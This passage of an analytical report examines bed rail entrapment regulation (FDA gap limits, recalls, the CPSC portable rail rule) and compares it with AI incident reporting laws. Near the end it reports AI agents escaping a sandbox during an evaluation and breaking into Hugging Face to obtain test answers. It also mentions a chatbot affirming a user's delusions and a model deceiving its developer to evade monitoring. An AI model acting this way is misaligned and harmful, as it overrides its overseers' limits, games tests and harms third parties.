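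Braun reports that health care staff tried the method in three rounds of testing. Some forgot to push the mattress away or pulled it towards the gap they were measuring, which would make a dangerous bed look safe. The workgroup also warns in its instructions that two people can get different results for the same bed. A limit of 120 mm therefore sounds more precise than the test is. However, the test could be done on a ward, whereas the IEC's methods were written mainly for laboratories.

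The FDA could not find a reliable way to measure the gaps around powered air mattresses, so it applied only the zone 1 limit to beds that use them, even though it knew of entrapments on such mattresses.

### Would the limits have prevented the reported deaths?

Workgroup members checked the proposed limits against the beds in the reports. When a report named the bed model, they asked the manufacturer for the size of the opening where the person had apparently been caught. Four manufacturers supplied measurements, which covered 215 of the 390 events (55%).

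The result was clearest for openings within the rail. The models involved had openings of 177 to 190 mm, far wider than the 120 mm limit. The FDA concluded that the limit might have prevented nearly all of these events. There is little reason to doubt this, because a head wider than the space between two bars cannot go through, whatever the mattress is like.

Under the rail, in zone 2, the gaps ranged from 76 to 191 mm, and the 120 mm limit would have prevented only about half of the events. The FDA suspected that some of them had happened at the end of the rail, where the limit is 60 mm. That limit would have ruled out every gap in the range. The FDA kept 120 mm for zone 2 because it thought that a patient's head would most likely enter the gap first.

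In zone 3, the gaps between rail and mattress measured 38 to 127 mm, so even the widest was only 7 mm over the 120 mm limit. If these were the true gaps, the limit would have done very little to prevent deaths in the zone where most seem to occur. But the manufacturers measured the gaps with the mattress uncompressed, and a person's weight would have widened them by an unknown amount. In zone 4, the gaps were 102 to 152 mm, all well above the 60 mm limit, though the reports did not establish whether the events had happened there.

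Much of this uncertainty comes from the reports. Most of those assigned to zone 2 recorded only that the person was caught "between the rail and the mattress", which could also mean zone 3 or 4. The manufacturers measured each model flat and with the mattresses they recommended for it, but the bed in the report may have had a different mattress, and the patient may have been sitting partly upright. The FDA called the results possible "best case measurements". Some gaps that met the limit in the manufacturer's test may have exceeded it at the time of the accident, so the estimate of one half for zone 2 may be too low.

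The study's design also had a flaw that better reports would not have fixed. The workgroup counted a limit as appropriate if the openings in the reported beds were larger than the limit. In zone 1, any limit up to 177 mm would have passed that test, even one of 50 mm. The study could therefore show that a limit was too loose, but not that it was stricter than necessary. It also had no comparison group of beds in which nobody had been trapped, so it could not show that accidents were more common in beds with wide gaps. The case for 120 mm rests on the size of a head, and the study mainly confirmed that real beds had larger openings.

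The manufacturers were also measuring their own products, and the workgroup compared their figures only in aggregate. The manufacturers may have been the only ones who could measure so many models, some of them old, but an independent laboratory could have repeated a sample of the measurements with several different mattresses.

The two deaths that Miles and Parker documented can be used to test the limits, because the gap sizes are known. The elderly woman's torso was caught in a gap of four inches (102 mm), which is within the limit for zone 3. Her bed might still have failed the cone test if the cone had sunk into a soft mattress edge, but a torso is much heavier than a 12-pound head and can push further into a gap.

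The man with the head injury slid between two rails and got stuck at the mattress frame. The FDA set no limit on either space. It expected the other limits, if met, to make entrapment at the frame less likely, and a smaller gap under the end of the upper rail might have saved him. Still, it is not clear that the limits would have prevented either death. Two cases are not enough to show how often this happens, but they are among the few for which anyone knows both how the person moved and what the gap was.

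### The same zones in portable rails

In the CPSC's later work on portable rails, staff sorted a separate set of 284 entrapment deaths from 2003 to 2021 by location. The CPSC based its mandatory standard on a voluntary one from 2017, which uses the FDA's four zones and the same cone and cylinder.

| Location | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Between the rail and the mattress (zone 2, 3 or 4) | 200 |
| Within the rail (zone 1) | 8 |
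| Against the outside of the rail | 5 |
| Between the rail and the headboard (zone 6) | 1 |
| Unknown | 70 |

The four zones therefore account for 208 of the 214 deaths that staff could locate, or 97%. CPSC staff thought most of the other 70 deaths were probably in the same zones. That is likely, but even if none were, the four zones would still account for 73% of all 284 deaths.

This is good evidence that the workgroup had looked in the right places. It is weaker evidence for leaving out the other three zones on hospital beds, because the CPSC found that those zones either did not apply to portable rails or could not be tested. Knowing the zone also doesn't show that the gap was over the limit. Like the FDA, the CPSC had difficulty telling zones 2, 3 and 4 apart, and it put 200 deaths in a single row. Zone 1, where the workgroup's check had worked best, had only eight deaths.

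In the cases the CPSC investigated in depth, the victim's torso was typically between the rail and the mattress frame, with the neck resting on the rail's lower bar. These cases raise the same doubt about zone 3 as the woman's death in the four-inch gap, because the FDA's limit assumes that the head goes in before the neck. The 2017 standard improved on the FDA's method in one respect, by requiring a portable rail for an adjustable bed to meet the requirements both with the bed flat and with its sections raised.

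### Why poor reports were enough

The workgroup could combine reports from 15 years because beds had changed little and the sizes of heads and necks had not changed. A death in 1986 and one in 1999 both involved a frame, a mattress and a rail in much the same arrangement. The zones were still useful two decades later for portable rails, which different companies made for ordinary beds.

Manufacturers could also measure and change the cause. The workgroup could borrow from existing standards for similar problems with gates and swimming pools. Once the limits existed, companies could design to them, and Jay Rachlin of the FDA later said that manufacturers had redesigned their frames and rails.

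Finally, the deaths resembled one another. Even a report with no detail beyond "between the rail and the mattress" ruled out several of the seven zones and suggested a mechanism. A few hundred such reports were enough to show where to look, even though the FDA did not know how many deaths went unreported. The unreported deaths would have misled it only if they had happened in different parts of the bed from the reported ones, and the CPSC's files, which came mostly from death certificates, suggest that they did not.

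A register of AI incidents could use the same method for a harm that recurred in a similar form. Reviewers would sort the reports by what the system did and by the circumstances, much as the workgroup sorted bed reports by zone and body part. Pooling reports from several years would be harder if the developer had replaced the model in the meantime, because an old report might describe behaviour that the current model no longer has. Even a clear pattern would not show how much of the behaviour is too much. For beds, existing tables of head and neck sizes showed how large a gap was too large. For a chatbot that agrees too readily with a user who is losing touch with reality, someone would have to find out how much agreement is dangerous for which users.

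## Voluntary limits, beds already in use, and recalls

The gap limits that the FDA published in March 2006 were voluntary. The guidance is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and its introduction defines "should" to mean that the agency suggests something but does not require it. A manufacturer could take another approach if it complied with the underlying law. A nursing home could measure its beds, find that they all failed and keep using them without violating the guidance.

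The limits had some indirect force over new beds. Federal manufacturing rules require makers of class II devices to follow design controls, which means setting requirements for a product and checking the design against them. The FDA recommended that these companies consider the limits when developing their controls, so an inspector could at least ask why a company had disregarded them. Six of the ten product types in the guidance are in class II, including powered beds. Manual and hydraulic beds are in class I, where the limits were only a recommendation.

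States and organisations that run hospitals could go further than the FDA. In joint answers to frequently asked questions, the workgroup and the FDA noted that some states had written all or part of the recommendations into their requirements. Elsewhere, an inspector might still treat the limits as best practice. The workgroup and the FDA did not list the states, and they advised facilities to ask their local health department.

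The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs its own hospitals, had a requirement on mattress gaps as early as 2001. In March 2005 the VA (2005) gave its facilities until the end of the month to check one type of bed against that requirement. It could order this because it owned the beds.

Nursing homes also had to follow rules about whether to use a rail at all. LTCCC, a group that campaigns for nursing home residents, reported in *Issue Alert Bed Rails* (2018) that the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid expected homes to explain a resident's particular risks from rails, how staff would reduce those risks, and which alternatives had failed or seemed unsuitable. The agency acknowledged that rails remained a significant risk for people with dementia or delirium even when a home had met all the requirements.

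### Why the FDA did not write a binding rule

The FDA's stated reason for making the limits voluntary is that entrapment had too many causes for one regulation. After the 1995 alert it met manufacturers, care providers, patient advocates and accident investigators, and concluded that "a single regulatory solution would not be effective". It therefore chose a voluntary consortium, the Hospital Bed Safety Workgroup, and drew on its expertise to write the guidance. This reasoning has some merit, because a rule for manufacturers cannot stop a nursing home from fitting a softer mattress or raising the rails for a confused patient. That is a reason to do more than regulate bed design, but it does not explain why the design limits themselves had to be voluntary.

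Larry Kessler, who had led the group, gave different reasons after he left the agency, according to a New York Times article reposted as Therapeutic Resources Blog's *After Dozens of Deaths, Inquiry Into Bed Rails* (2012). He acknowledged that resistance from manufacturers had been a factor but thought Congress was a bigger one. A few years before the work on beds began, Congress had told the FDA to ease the burden on companies, and Kessler believed that getting regulations through "would have been impossible" in that climate. He probably had in mind the 1997 legislation that also led the FDA to exempt powered beds from premarket notification.

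The condition of the existing beds was another obstacle. Kessler said that none of the rails in use at the time would have passed the limits if the FDA had made them mandatory. The measurements that manufacturers gave the workgroup are consistent with this. Every opening they measured within a rail or at the end of one was over the limit, although the measurements covered only models from entrapment reports. Forcing companies to improve their designs and replace older rails could have cost manufacturers and facilities hundreds of millions of dollars.

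Nobody had analysed what it would cost manufacturers to reduce the hazards, so it is hard to say whether the cost would have been too high. A hypothetical replacement programme that cost $500 million and prevented ten deaths a year for 15 years would have cost about $3.3 million per death prevented, which is within what US agencies have usually been willing to impose for safety. If it had cost $900 million and prevented five deaths a year over the same period, the cost per death prevented would have been $12 million, and the case for replacing the beds would have been doubtful. The FDA could also have tried to make the limits binding for new beds only, which would have avoided the cost of replacement but not the objections in Congress.

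The FDA decided against requiring warning labels as well. The workgroup had considered them, but manufacturers resisted, citing legal issues. According to a log of a workgroup meeting in 2000 and interviews for the article, the agency also worried about added costs for small manufacturers and the difficulty of getting regulations approved. A label costs far less than a new rail, so the expense of redesign cannot have been the only obstacle.

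Steven Miles, who had alerted federal regulators to the deaths in 1995, said in a 2006 story by the public radio network NPR that the FDA had done too little, too late. The lateness is hard to dispute, because the limits came 11 years after his alert. By "too little", Miles meant that even with the new guidelines, patients could not rely on hospitals and nursing homes to find the dangerous beds. He advised families to check for themselves by pushing the mattress to the far side of the bed and seeing whether four fingers would fit in the gap. Four fingers are perhaps 70 or 80 mm across, so this test is much stricter than the FDA's 120 mm limit.

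Miles was right about enforcement, but the guidance did some good. Reported deaths fell after 2008, though the guidance may not have been the cause. A spokeswoman for Invacare, which makes medical beds and rails, said that the guidance had "certainly had an impact on the industry" and that newer rails were better designed. Invacare has an interest in saying so, but her account fits Jay Rachlin's description of redesigned frames and rails.

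### Beds already in use

The FDA considers a hospital bed a legacy bed as soon as it is in use. The recommendations covered most legacy beds, but the agency left the work to the facilities that owned them. It encouraged each facility to run a bed safety programme, which might include measuring the gaps again as beds wore out or had parts replaced. It also asked facilities to make sure that a fix did not create a new danger. Each facility decided who would do the measuring and who would pay for the repairs.

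Measuring the beds was relatively inexpensive. The FDA and the workgroup estimated that it would take 15 minutes per bed, or 50 hours for a hospital with 200 beds. At that rate, measuring all 2.5 million hospital and nursing home beds in the country would take 625,000 hours, or about 300 people working full time for a year.

A facility that measured its beds might have to act on the results. William Hyman, a professor of biomedical engineering at Texas A&M University, warned in PSQH's *Dangerous Bed Rails Live On* that a patient might be killed by a bed that the facility knew, or "should have known", did not meet the limits. He wanted facilities to consider replacing such beds. A nervous administrator could take this warning as a reason not to measure, although "should have known" suggests that ignorance would be a poor defence.

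The FDA made it easier for manufacturers to fix old beds. Part 806 of the federal device regulations normally requires a company to report to the agency when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. In the guidance, the FDA said it did not intend to take action against companies that failed to report corrections made in response to the limits. Its reason was that beds change with wear and with new mattresses and parts. Companies were still supposed to keep their own records of these corrections.

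This probably encouraged some repairs, since a company could send out a better rail or a filler for a gap without the publicity of a recall. But it also meant that the FDA gave up the simplest way to find out how many old beds had been fixed. Reported deaths later fell, but the agency had no matching count of corrected beds, which is one reason it is so hard to tell whether the guidance caused the decline.

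Beds in private homes were the hardest to reach. The workgroup's documents make nobody responsible for assessing them. The joint answers suggest only that the people who recommend and supply such beds should be aware of the risk. Hyman pointed out that many home care orders are written just as "hospital bed", without specifying whether to include rails or what kind. The equipment supplier then decides, perhaps from a stock of old and new products.

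In 2021 Stryker, a large manufacturer, recalled hospital beds meant for health care facilities because residential customers had received them. The labels stated the correct setting, but according to the FDA's record, people at home might not know about or fully understand instructions written for professionals.

Canada also relied on guidance. Its health department, Health Canada, adopted similar recommendations in 2008. The draft included a form for reporting entrapments and, unlike the American document, advice on the reliability of rail latches. In April 2017 Health Canada wrote to health professionals that it was still receiving reports of entrapment, some of them fatal. The letter does not show whether there were fewer than before.

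### How a device recall works

A recall usually begins when the manufacturer learns of a problem from complaints or its own tests and decides to correct the device where it is or remove it from use. The FDA's *Class 3 Device Recall Clinitron Rite Hite Bed* (2012) explains that the agency opens a public record when a company starts such an action. If the agency then identifies a violation, it classifies the action as a recall. Class I, the most serious, means there is a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious injury or death (FDA). Device classes are numbered in the opposite order, with class III carrying the highest risk.

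The Clinitron recall is a small example of the process working. In October 2011 Hill-Rom, which made the bed, found that its headboards did not meet a safety standard for force and that a rail had a weld problem. The parts had no serial numbers, but a stamped mark on the mounting post identified them. Hill-Rom wrote to its customers in February 2012. Its technicians were to check beds at scheduled maintenance or before each rental and replace the faulty parts by July. The recall covered 70 rails and 103 headboards, and the FDA closed it in December.

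Section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also lets the FDA order a recall if it finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause serious harm to health or death. The agency must first order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it, and the company can ask for a hearing. A recall order under this section cannot take devices back from individuals, who must be notified instead. So even if the FDA had been willing to order a recall of bed rails, it could not have ordered companies to collect the ones that families owned.

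The FDA can classify a correction as a recall only if the product is in violation. Because the gap limit is voluntary, a bed with a 150 mm gap is not in violation merely for exceeding it. The agency would have to show that the bed broke some other rule.

### Did any company recall a bed for its gaps?

Hyman, writing some time after the Canadian guidance of 2008, wrote that there "does not appear to have ever been a recall" or other withdrawal of rails or beds because they did not meet the newer guidelines. An article in McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, made the narrower point that the FDA had not ordered recalls. It added that some manufacturers had designed safer rails without replacing the ones already in use.

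The action against Vail Products looks at first like a counterexample. Vail, of Toledo, Ohio, made padded beds with a canopy of nylon netting that zipped shut. Carers used them for adults and children who might fall or wander because of seizures, spasms or cognitive impairment. On 22 March 2005 the FDA and the Department of Justice seized every bed of three models at Vail's plant. In June the company stopped making them and announced a class I recall. Vail had distributed about 5,000 beds, and the FDA (2005) knew of about 30 incidents, including at least eight deaths from entrapment, falls and other causes.

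But the seizure came a year before the guidance and was not based on any limit on the size of gaps. According to Medical Device Daily, the FDA believed that Vail had not followed the manufacturing rules. It also considered the beds misbranded, a legal term that covers devices dangerous to health when used as the label suggests, and cited inadequate directions and warnings. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Enclosed Canopy Beds* (2003) records a lesser recall by Vail of one model two years before the seizure.

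This case doesn't refute Hyman's claim, but it weakens the idea that the FDA was powerless without a binding limit. The agency could in principle have argued that a rail with a 180 mm opening was dangerous when used as the label suggested. It may have acted against Vail partly because the danger was easy to see. Eight deaths among 5,000 beds is 1.6 per thousand. All the entrapment deaths reported in ordinary hospital beds over 21 years, divided by the 2.5 million beds in use, come to less than 0.2 per thousand. Vail was also a single company with three models, whereas a case against rails with wide openings would have involved much of the industry.

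The recall did not remove all the beds either. Vail mailed customers new manuals and warning labels but could no longer supply spare parts or kits for modifying the beds. The FDA advised people to stop using the beds and gave precautions for those who had no alternative. The Department of Veterans Affairs let its hospitals keep using them case by case because it thought an enclosed bed was sometimes the most humane and least restrictive choice.

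Two later recalls come closer to what Hyman was looking for. According to the FDA's record, Hill-Rom wrote to customers in April 2008 about 69 units connected with its bed upgrade kits, and arranged for technicians to check that nobody had installed a kit in a way that left an entrapment gap. This recall was over a gap, but the concern was how people had fitted the kits, not the bed's original dimensions.

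The clearest case came in October 2018, probably after Hyman wrote. Stryker recalled a hospital bed with an optional high rail because it might not comply with the international standard for medical beds, and this posed "a potential risk of entrapment" (AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0439-2019* (2018), a copy of the FDA's record). Stryker had sold the bed in 49 states, Washington DC and Canada. That standard replaced the one the FDA had compared with its own limits in 2006. If it counts as one of the newer guidelines, the claim that no company ever recalled a bed for failing to meet them is no longer true.

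The Stryker recall also suggests how a voluntary limit can acquire some force. A company that says its bed conforms to a standard is making a promise to customers. If a rail turns out not to conform, the company has a defect to correct, even though no law required it to adopt the standard. A company that never promised conformity would not have that defect to correct.

Still, the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many dangerous beds companies corrected. The FDA had told them that it would not pursue unreported corrections made in response to its guidance, so many such corrections may have left no public record. Even if Hyman was right that there had been no recalls for missing the limits when he wrote, some companies may have been replacing rails without reporting it.

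Recalls have also covered combinations of products. In 2013 Hill-Rom recalled 4,121 units of a bed used with particular mattresses (RecallCheck's *TotalCare Bed used with AccuMax Quantum VPC mattress* (2013)). In October 2025 Stryker recalled certain beds for very heavy patients, along with a type of mattress, because customers had bought both at about the same time and might be using them together. Nobody had tested them for compatibility, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0918-2026* (2025). Stryker had apparently noticed the purchases in its sales records, which a manufacturer could not do if the customer had bought the mattress from another company.

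In such cases a company may be able to do little more than advise customers. Medline, a medical equipment supplier, warned customers that its home care beds could trap people when combined with other companies' rails or accessories, and reported two injuries and one death. The FDA's *Electronic Homecare Bed Correction* places the action, which also concerns a fire risk, in the most serious class of recall. But Medline only updated the instructions and told customers to use its own rails. The beds stayed in people's homes, where it can take longer to notice that someone is trapped.

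### Portable rails and the gap between two agencies

Clara Marshall, who had dementia, moved into an assisted living home in Vancouver, Washington, in November 2006. Five months later, at age 81, she was found dead with her neck caught in a bed rail. Her daughter, Gloria Black, later alleged in court filings that staff had suggested buying the rail after a fall and that nobody had warned the family of the danger. Black began writing to the FDA and the CPSC, and found that both agencies had known about such deaths for more than a decade.

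Neither agency accepted responsibility for portable rails. The FDA held that a rail for an ordinary bed was a medical device only if the seller made a medical claim for it, such as that it would keep an Alzheimer's patient from falling out of bed. Otherwise it was a consumer product and belonged to the CPSC. But the CPSC had long maintained that bed rails were medical devices and outside its mandate. McKnight's reported that Representative Edward Markey asked in November 2012 for a national task force to close any regulatory gaps.

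The Bedside Assistant, a handle that slides under a mattress, shows how the distinction worked. In May 2011 Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban and recall it, after finding four deaths linked to it in the FDA's own reports since 1999. On its website, the maker recommended the handle for anyone who used a cane or walker or felt dizzy, and claimed that people weakened by Parkinson's disease, chemotherapy and stroke had tested it.

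After receiving the petition, the FDA contacted the company about these claims, and the company rewrote them to say the handle was for anyone who "simply needs something to hold on to". The new slogan still included the words "Makes any bed a safer bed". The handle was the same, and presumably so were most of its buyers. In December 2013 the FDA denied the petition because the product was not a medical device, according to Public Citizen's *Portable Bed Rails Pose Life-Threatening Risk to Elderly, Frail Adults* (2014).

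The decision may have been legally correct, since whether a product is a device depends on what its maker intends it for. But it was bad for safety, because a company could leave the FDA's jurisdiction by changing a few sentences on a website. Public Citizen believed that the split also left many deaths unreported, because people did not realise that a portable rail could be a medical device.

### From petition to rule

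A 2010 letter from Black had helped prompt the CPSC to study the problem. In October 2012 its staff reported 155 deaths since January 2003. They also estimated that 36,900 people had gone to emergency departments with rail injuries between 2003 and 2011, mostly cuts, bruises and fractures.

In 2013 the CPSC received two requests to ban portable bed rails for adults or, failing that, to set a mandatory standard. Black submitted one with a consumer federation, an organisation for long-term care residents and 60 other groups, and Public Citizen submitted the other. Public Citizen doubted that a standard or warning labels would be enough, because the handles could slip out of place and a soft or worn mattress could make even a small gap dangerous.

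The same year, ASTM International, a private standards organisation, set up a committee to write a voluntary standard for bed rails. CPSC staff recommended waiting for it, and the commissioners voted to defer the petition in April 2014 and again in April 2015. ASTM published the standard in August 2017. CBS News later reported that the campaign for a ban had largely fizzled and that the agencies had concentrated on recalls and voluntary standards instead.

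The law gave the CPSC a reason to wait. When an industry has adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, the commission may issue a mandatory one only if it finds that the voluntary standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately or that companies are unlikely to substantially comply with it. Waiting would have made sense if there had been signs that companies would follow the standard once it existed. The CPSC let seven years pass between the petition and its staff's review of the result in July 2020.

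Staff concluded that the standard would adequately address the known hazards if the commission changed some of the physical tests, labels and instructions. But none of the rails they tested from the market complied. In June 2020 the agency wrote to 19 manufacturers, urging them to stop making and selling rails that did not meet the standard. A second round of testing still found rails that did not comply. The commission granted the petition in March 2022, proposed a rule that November and approved it by four votes to none in July 2023. The rule took effect on 21 August, more than ten years after the petition. At the average rate in the CPSC's files, about 160 people would have died in portable rails over that time, though nobody knows how many of them a rule would have saved.

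Voluntary limits seem to have changed hospital beds but had no visible effect on portable rails, even though the standard for portable rails used the same zones and test tools. The difference may be due to the buyers. A hospital buys many beds at once, employs people who know about entrapment, and has to answer to inspectors. Hyman advised facilities to demand written certification from the manufacturer and to look elsewhere if the manufacturer resisted. A family looking for a rail online would probably not know to ask about a standard. The average portable rail cost $50 in 2021, and a company that paid to meet the standard could easily lose sales to a cheaper rail that looked much the same.

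The market was also small. In 2021 staff found 12 companies selling 65 models online, and the market's total revenue was about $9 million a year. With so few companies, voluntary compliance should have been easy to organise if they had wanted it.

The CPSC estimated that the rule would cost about $2 million a year and bring benefits of up to $298 million. The cost is about $11 for each of the 180,000 rails sold in 2021, or a little over a fifth of the average price. Manufacturers could have paid for the same changes in 2017, but the increase is noticeable for a family, which may explain why no company wanted to go first. The benefits are an upper estimate, but the rule would pay for itself if it achieved even 1% of them.

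### Recalls under the mandatory standard

The CPSC could arrange recalls without the rule. In December 2021, Drive DeVilbiss Healthcare recalled about 496,100 rails in the United States, Canada and Mexico after two deaths (CPSC, *Drive DeVilbiss Healthcare Recalls Adult Portable Bed Rails After Two Deaths*, 2021). The largest recall came after the rule took effect (CPSC, *Medline Industries Recalls 1.5 Million Adult Portable Bed Rails*, 2024). The table also includes the two 2026 recalls mentioned earlier.

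| Recall | Seller | Number of rails | Deaths cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Drive DeVilbiss Healthcare | 496,100 | 2 |
| May 2024 | Medline | 1.5 million | 2 |
| March 2026 | Vive Health | 122,000 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Xentrawave | 2,114 | 1 |

These four recalls cite seven deaths, whereas the CPSC's files contain 310 from 2003 to 2021. Much of the difference may come from poor identification of the rails, because most of the 310 deaths were counted from death certificates and similar records that give little detail. A death recorded without the rail's make or model can help justify a general rule, but not the recall of a particular rail.

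Medline recalled more rails than the whole market would sell in eight years at the 2021 rate, so either the market had once been much larger or the CPSC's sales estimate was too low. Either way, most of these rails were probably already in homes when the rule took effect. The rule applies only to rails made after that date, so older ones, like legacy hospital beds, can stay in use unless a recall reaches the owner. The contact details on Drive DeVilbiss's recall notice were still being updated in March 2026, more than four years after the recall began.

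Since 2023, it has been illegal to sell a new rail that fails the ASTM standard. Before that, a company could ignore the standard without breaking the law, and the CPSC had to show that the particular product was dangerous. Now the CPSC can establish a violation with a failed test, even if nobody has died.

Someone still has to do the test, however, and the CPSC does not approve rails before they go on sale. Twenty-one months after the rule took effect, Xentrawave's rail went on sale in violation of it. Sales ended in March 2026, and the recall came eight months later. Death certificate data lag, so it is too early to say how many deaths the rule has prevented.

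The rule is also harder to enforce against a seller that will not cooperate. In April 2026 an online seller of portable rails would not agree to a recall, so the CPSC issued a public warning instead. The commission can order a recall after a hearing, but that takes time, and an order may achieve little against a company with no staff or property in the United States. The CPSC can use a warning to tell people to stop using a rail and throw it away, but not to make the seller contact buyers or refund their money.

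## Which AI harms the law requires companies to report

A nursing home must report a death to the FDA if one of its beds may have contributed. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring AI companies to report some incidents. The state laws cover a much narrower range of harm than the FDA rule, and one of the two European reporting requirements will probably have little effect before December 2027.

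### The duties and when they apply

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, education and migration, and some built into products that other EU laws regulate. Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing a "systemic risk". The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting covers only Article 73.

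In the United States, the reporting duties apply to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 was the first of these laws. New York amended its RAISE Act to match most of it, and Illinois's SB 315 follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

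The Article 73 deadlines below come from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, and the SB 53 deadlines come from the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The New York deadlines come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, and the Illinois deadlines come from *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*.

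| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system (in some cases the deployer) | Serious incident | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Serious incident | European AI Office | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
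| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | State agency | 72 hours | Separate maximum for repeat violations |

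In California and New York, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell the police or another suitable public safety agency within 24 hours.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. New York's penalty for failing to report applies only to "large" frontier developers (annual revenue above $500 million). Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they seem to face no fine if they don't. Still, the hospitals that the FDA caught failing to report deaths in 2015 faced no penalty either.

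California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, although many of the Illinois duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In Europe, Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

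It is less clear whether Article 73 applies yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the main rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for those inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed rules, so it may formally apply already. But the postponed rules include the one that determines which systems are high-risk. Until that rule applies, it is hard to see which systems a company would have to report on.

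Even then, companies will report many harms under other rules. The Commission's draft guidance proposes that companies in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure, use Article 73 only for violations of fundamental rights. Cars and medical devices that use AI also have their own reporting rules.

None of these laws will create a public database like the FDA's. California exempts the reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services will instead publish a yearly summary from 2027, with the companies' names removed. New York will do something similar from January 2028. EU authorities must protect confidential information they receive. Hignett and Griffiths could compare types of bed rail because the FDA publishes individual reports without naming the hospital. An outside researcher could not compare AI systems this way from a yearly total.

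### How the triggers differ from the device rule

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. The system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidelines:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
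- serious harm to property or the environment.

The American definition is different. All three states use the same one, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed four kinds of critical safety incident in its analysis of SB 53:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
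- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

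The European rule on deaths is close to the FDA's "may have" standard. The provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship between its system and the death, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. SB 53 requires a report only once the developer has discovered an incident in which loss of control caused an injury. A cautious company might report on suspicion, but another could reasonably wait for the results of its investigation. New York's version is stricter because the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

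The device rule also applies regardless of how the harm happened. A hospital had to report a death whether the patient had gone through the bars of a rail or slid down beside the mattress, and it didn't have to identify the mechanism first. As a result, the FDA received reports from all seven zones. The state laws specify both the harm and the mechanism. SB 53 does not require a report of a single death unless it involves stolen parameters, loss of control, or deception of the developer. People die in bed rails one at a time, so a rule that applied only to incidents with at least 50 deaths would not have required hospitals to report any of them.

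Suppose the isolated user of the hypothetical companion chatbot described earlier dies after months of conversations in which the chatbot agreed with his delusions. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because nobody stole the model, the developer never lost control of it in the usual sense, and only one person died. California regulates companion chatbots separately, but SB 53 is meant to warn the state about frontier models, and the state would not learn of this death through it.

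The chatbot would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either, because companionship is not among the listed uses. But if it runs on a model with systemic risk, Article 55 would apply to the model's developer. A death that the model indirectly led to could then be a serious incident, even though another company sold the chatbot. The European duty therefore covers a case that the American ones do not, provided that the developer learns of the death.

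All of these laws cover near misses poorly, though the device rule does include dangerous malfunctions that hurt nobody. The closest equivalent in SB 53 is the deception trigger, which does not require that anyone was harmed. But it covers only one kind of malfunction, and the feared result must be a catastrophe rather than a single injury. The European definition has no equivalent. An infringement of fundamental rights can count even if nobody is physically injured, but it must have occurred.

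### The Hugging Face intrusion

An event in July 2026 tested these definitions. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running an internal evaluation of how well its models could hack. During this evaluation, its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through software on their own, broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

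For the test, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, the models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers, apparently without instructions from a person.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not give exact dates for the intrusion. It appeared on a Thursday, and Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the attack earlier that week and that the attacker had moved through its systems over a weekend. The sequence was probably this:

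- **11–12 July:** The agents move through several of Hugging Face's internal systems.
- **13–16 July:** Hugging Face detects the intrusion and removes the attacker.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publishes its account. It has already told law enforcement, but it does not know which AI model the attacker used.
- **By 21 July:** OpenAI connects the attack to its own test.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible.

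The agents had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

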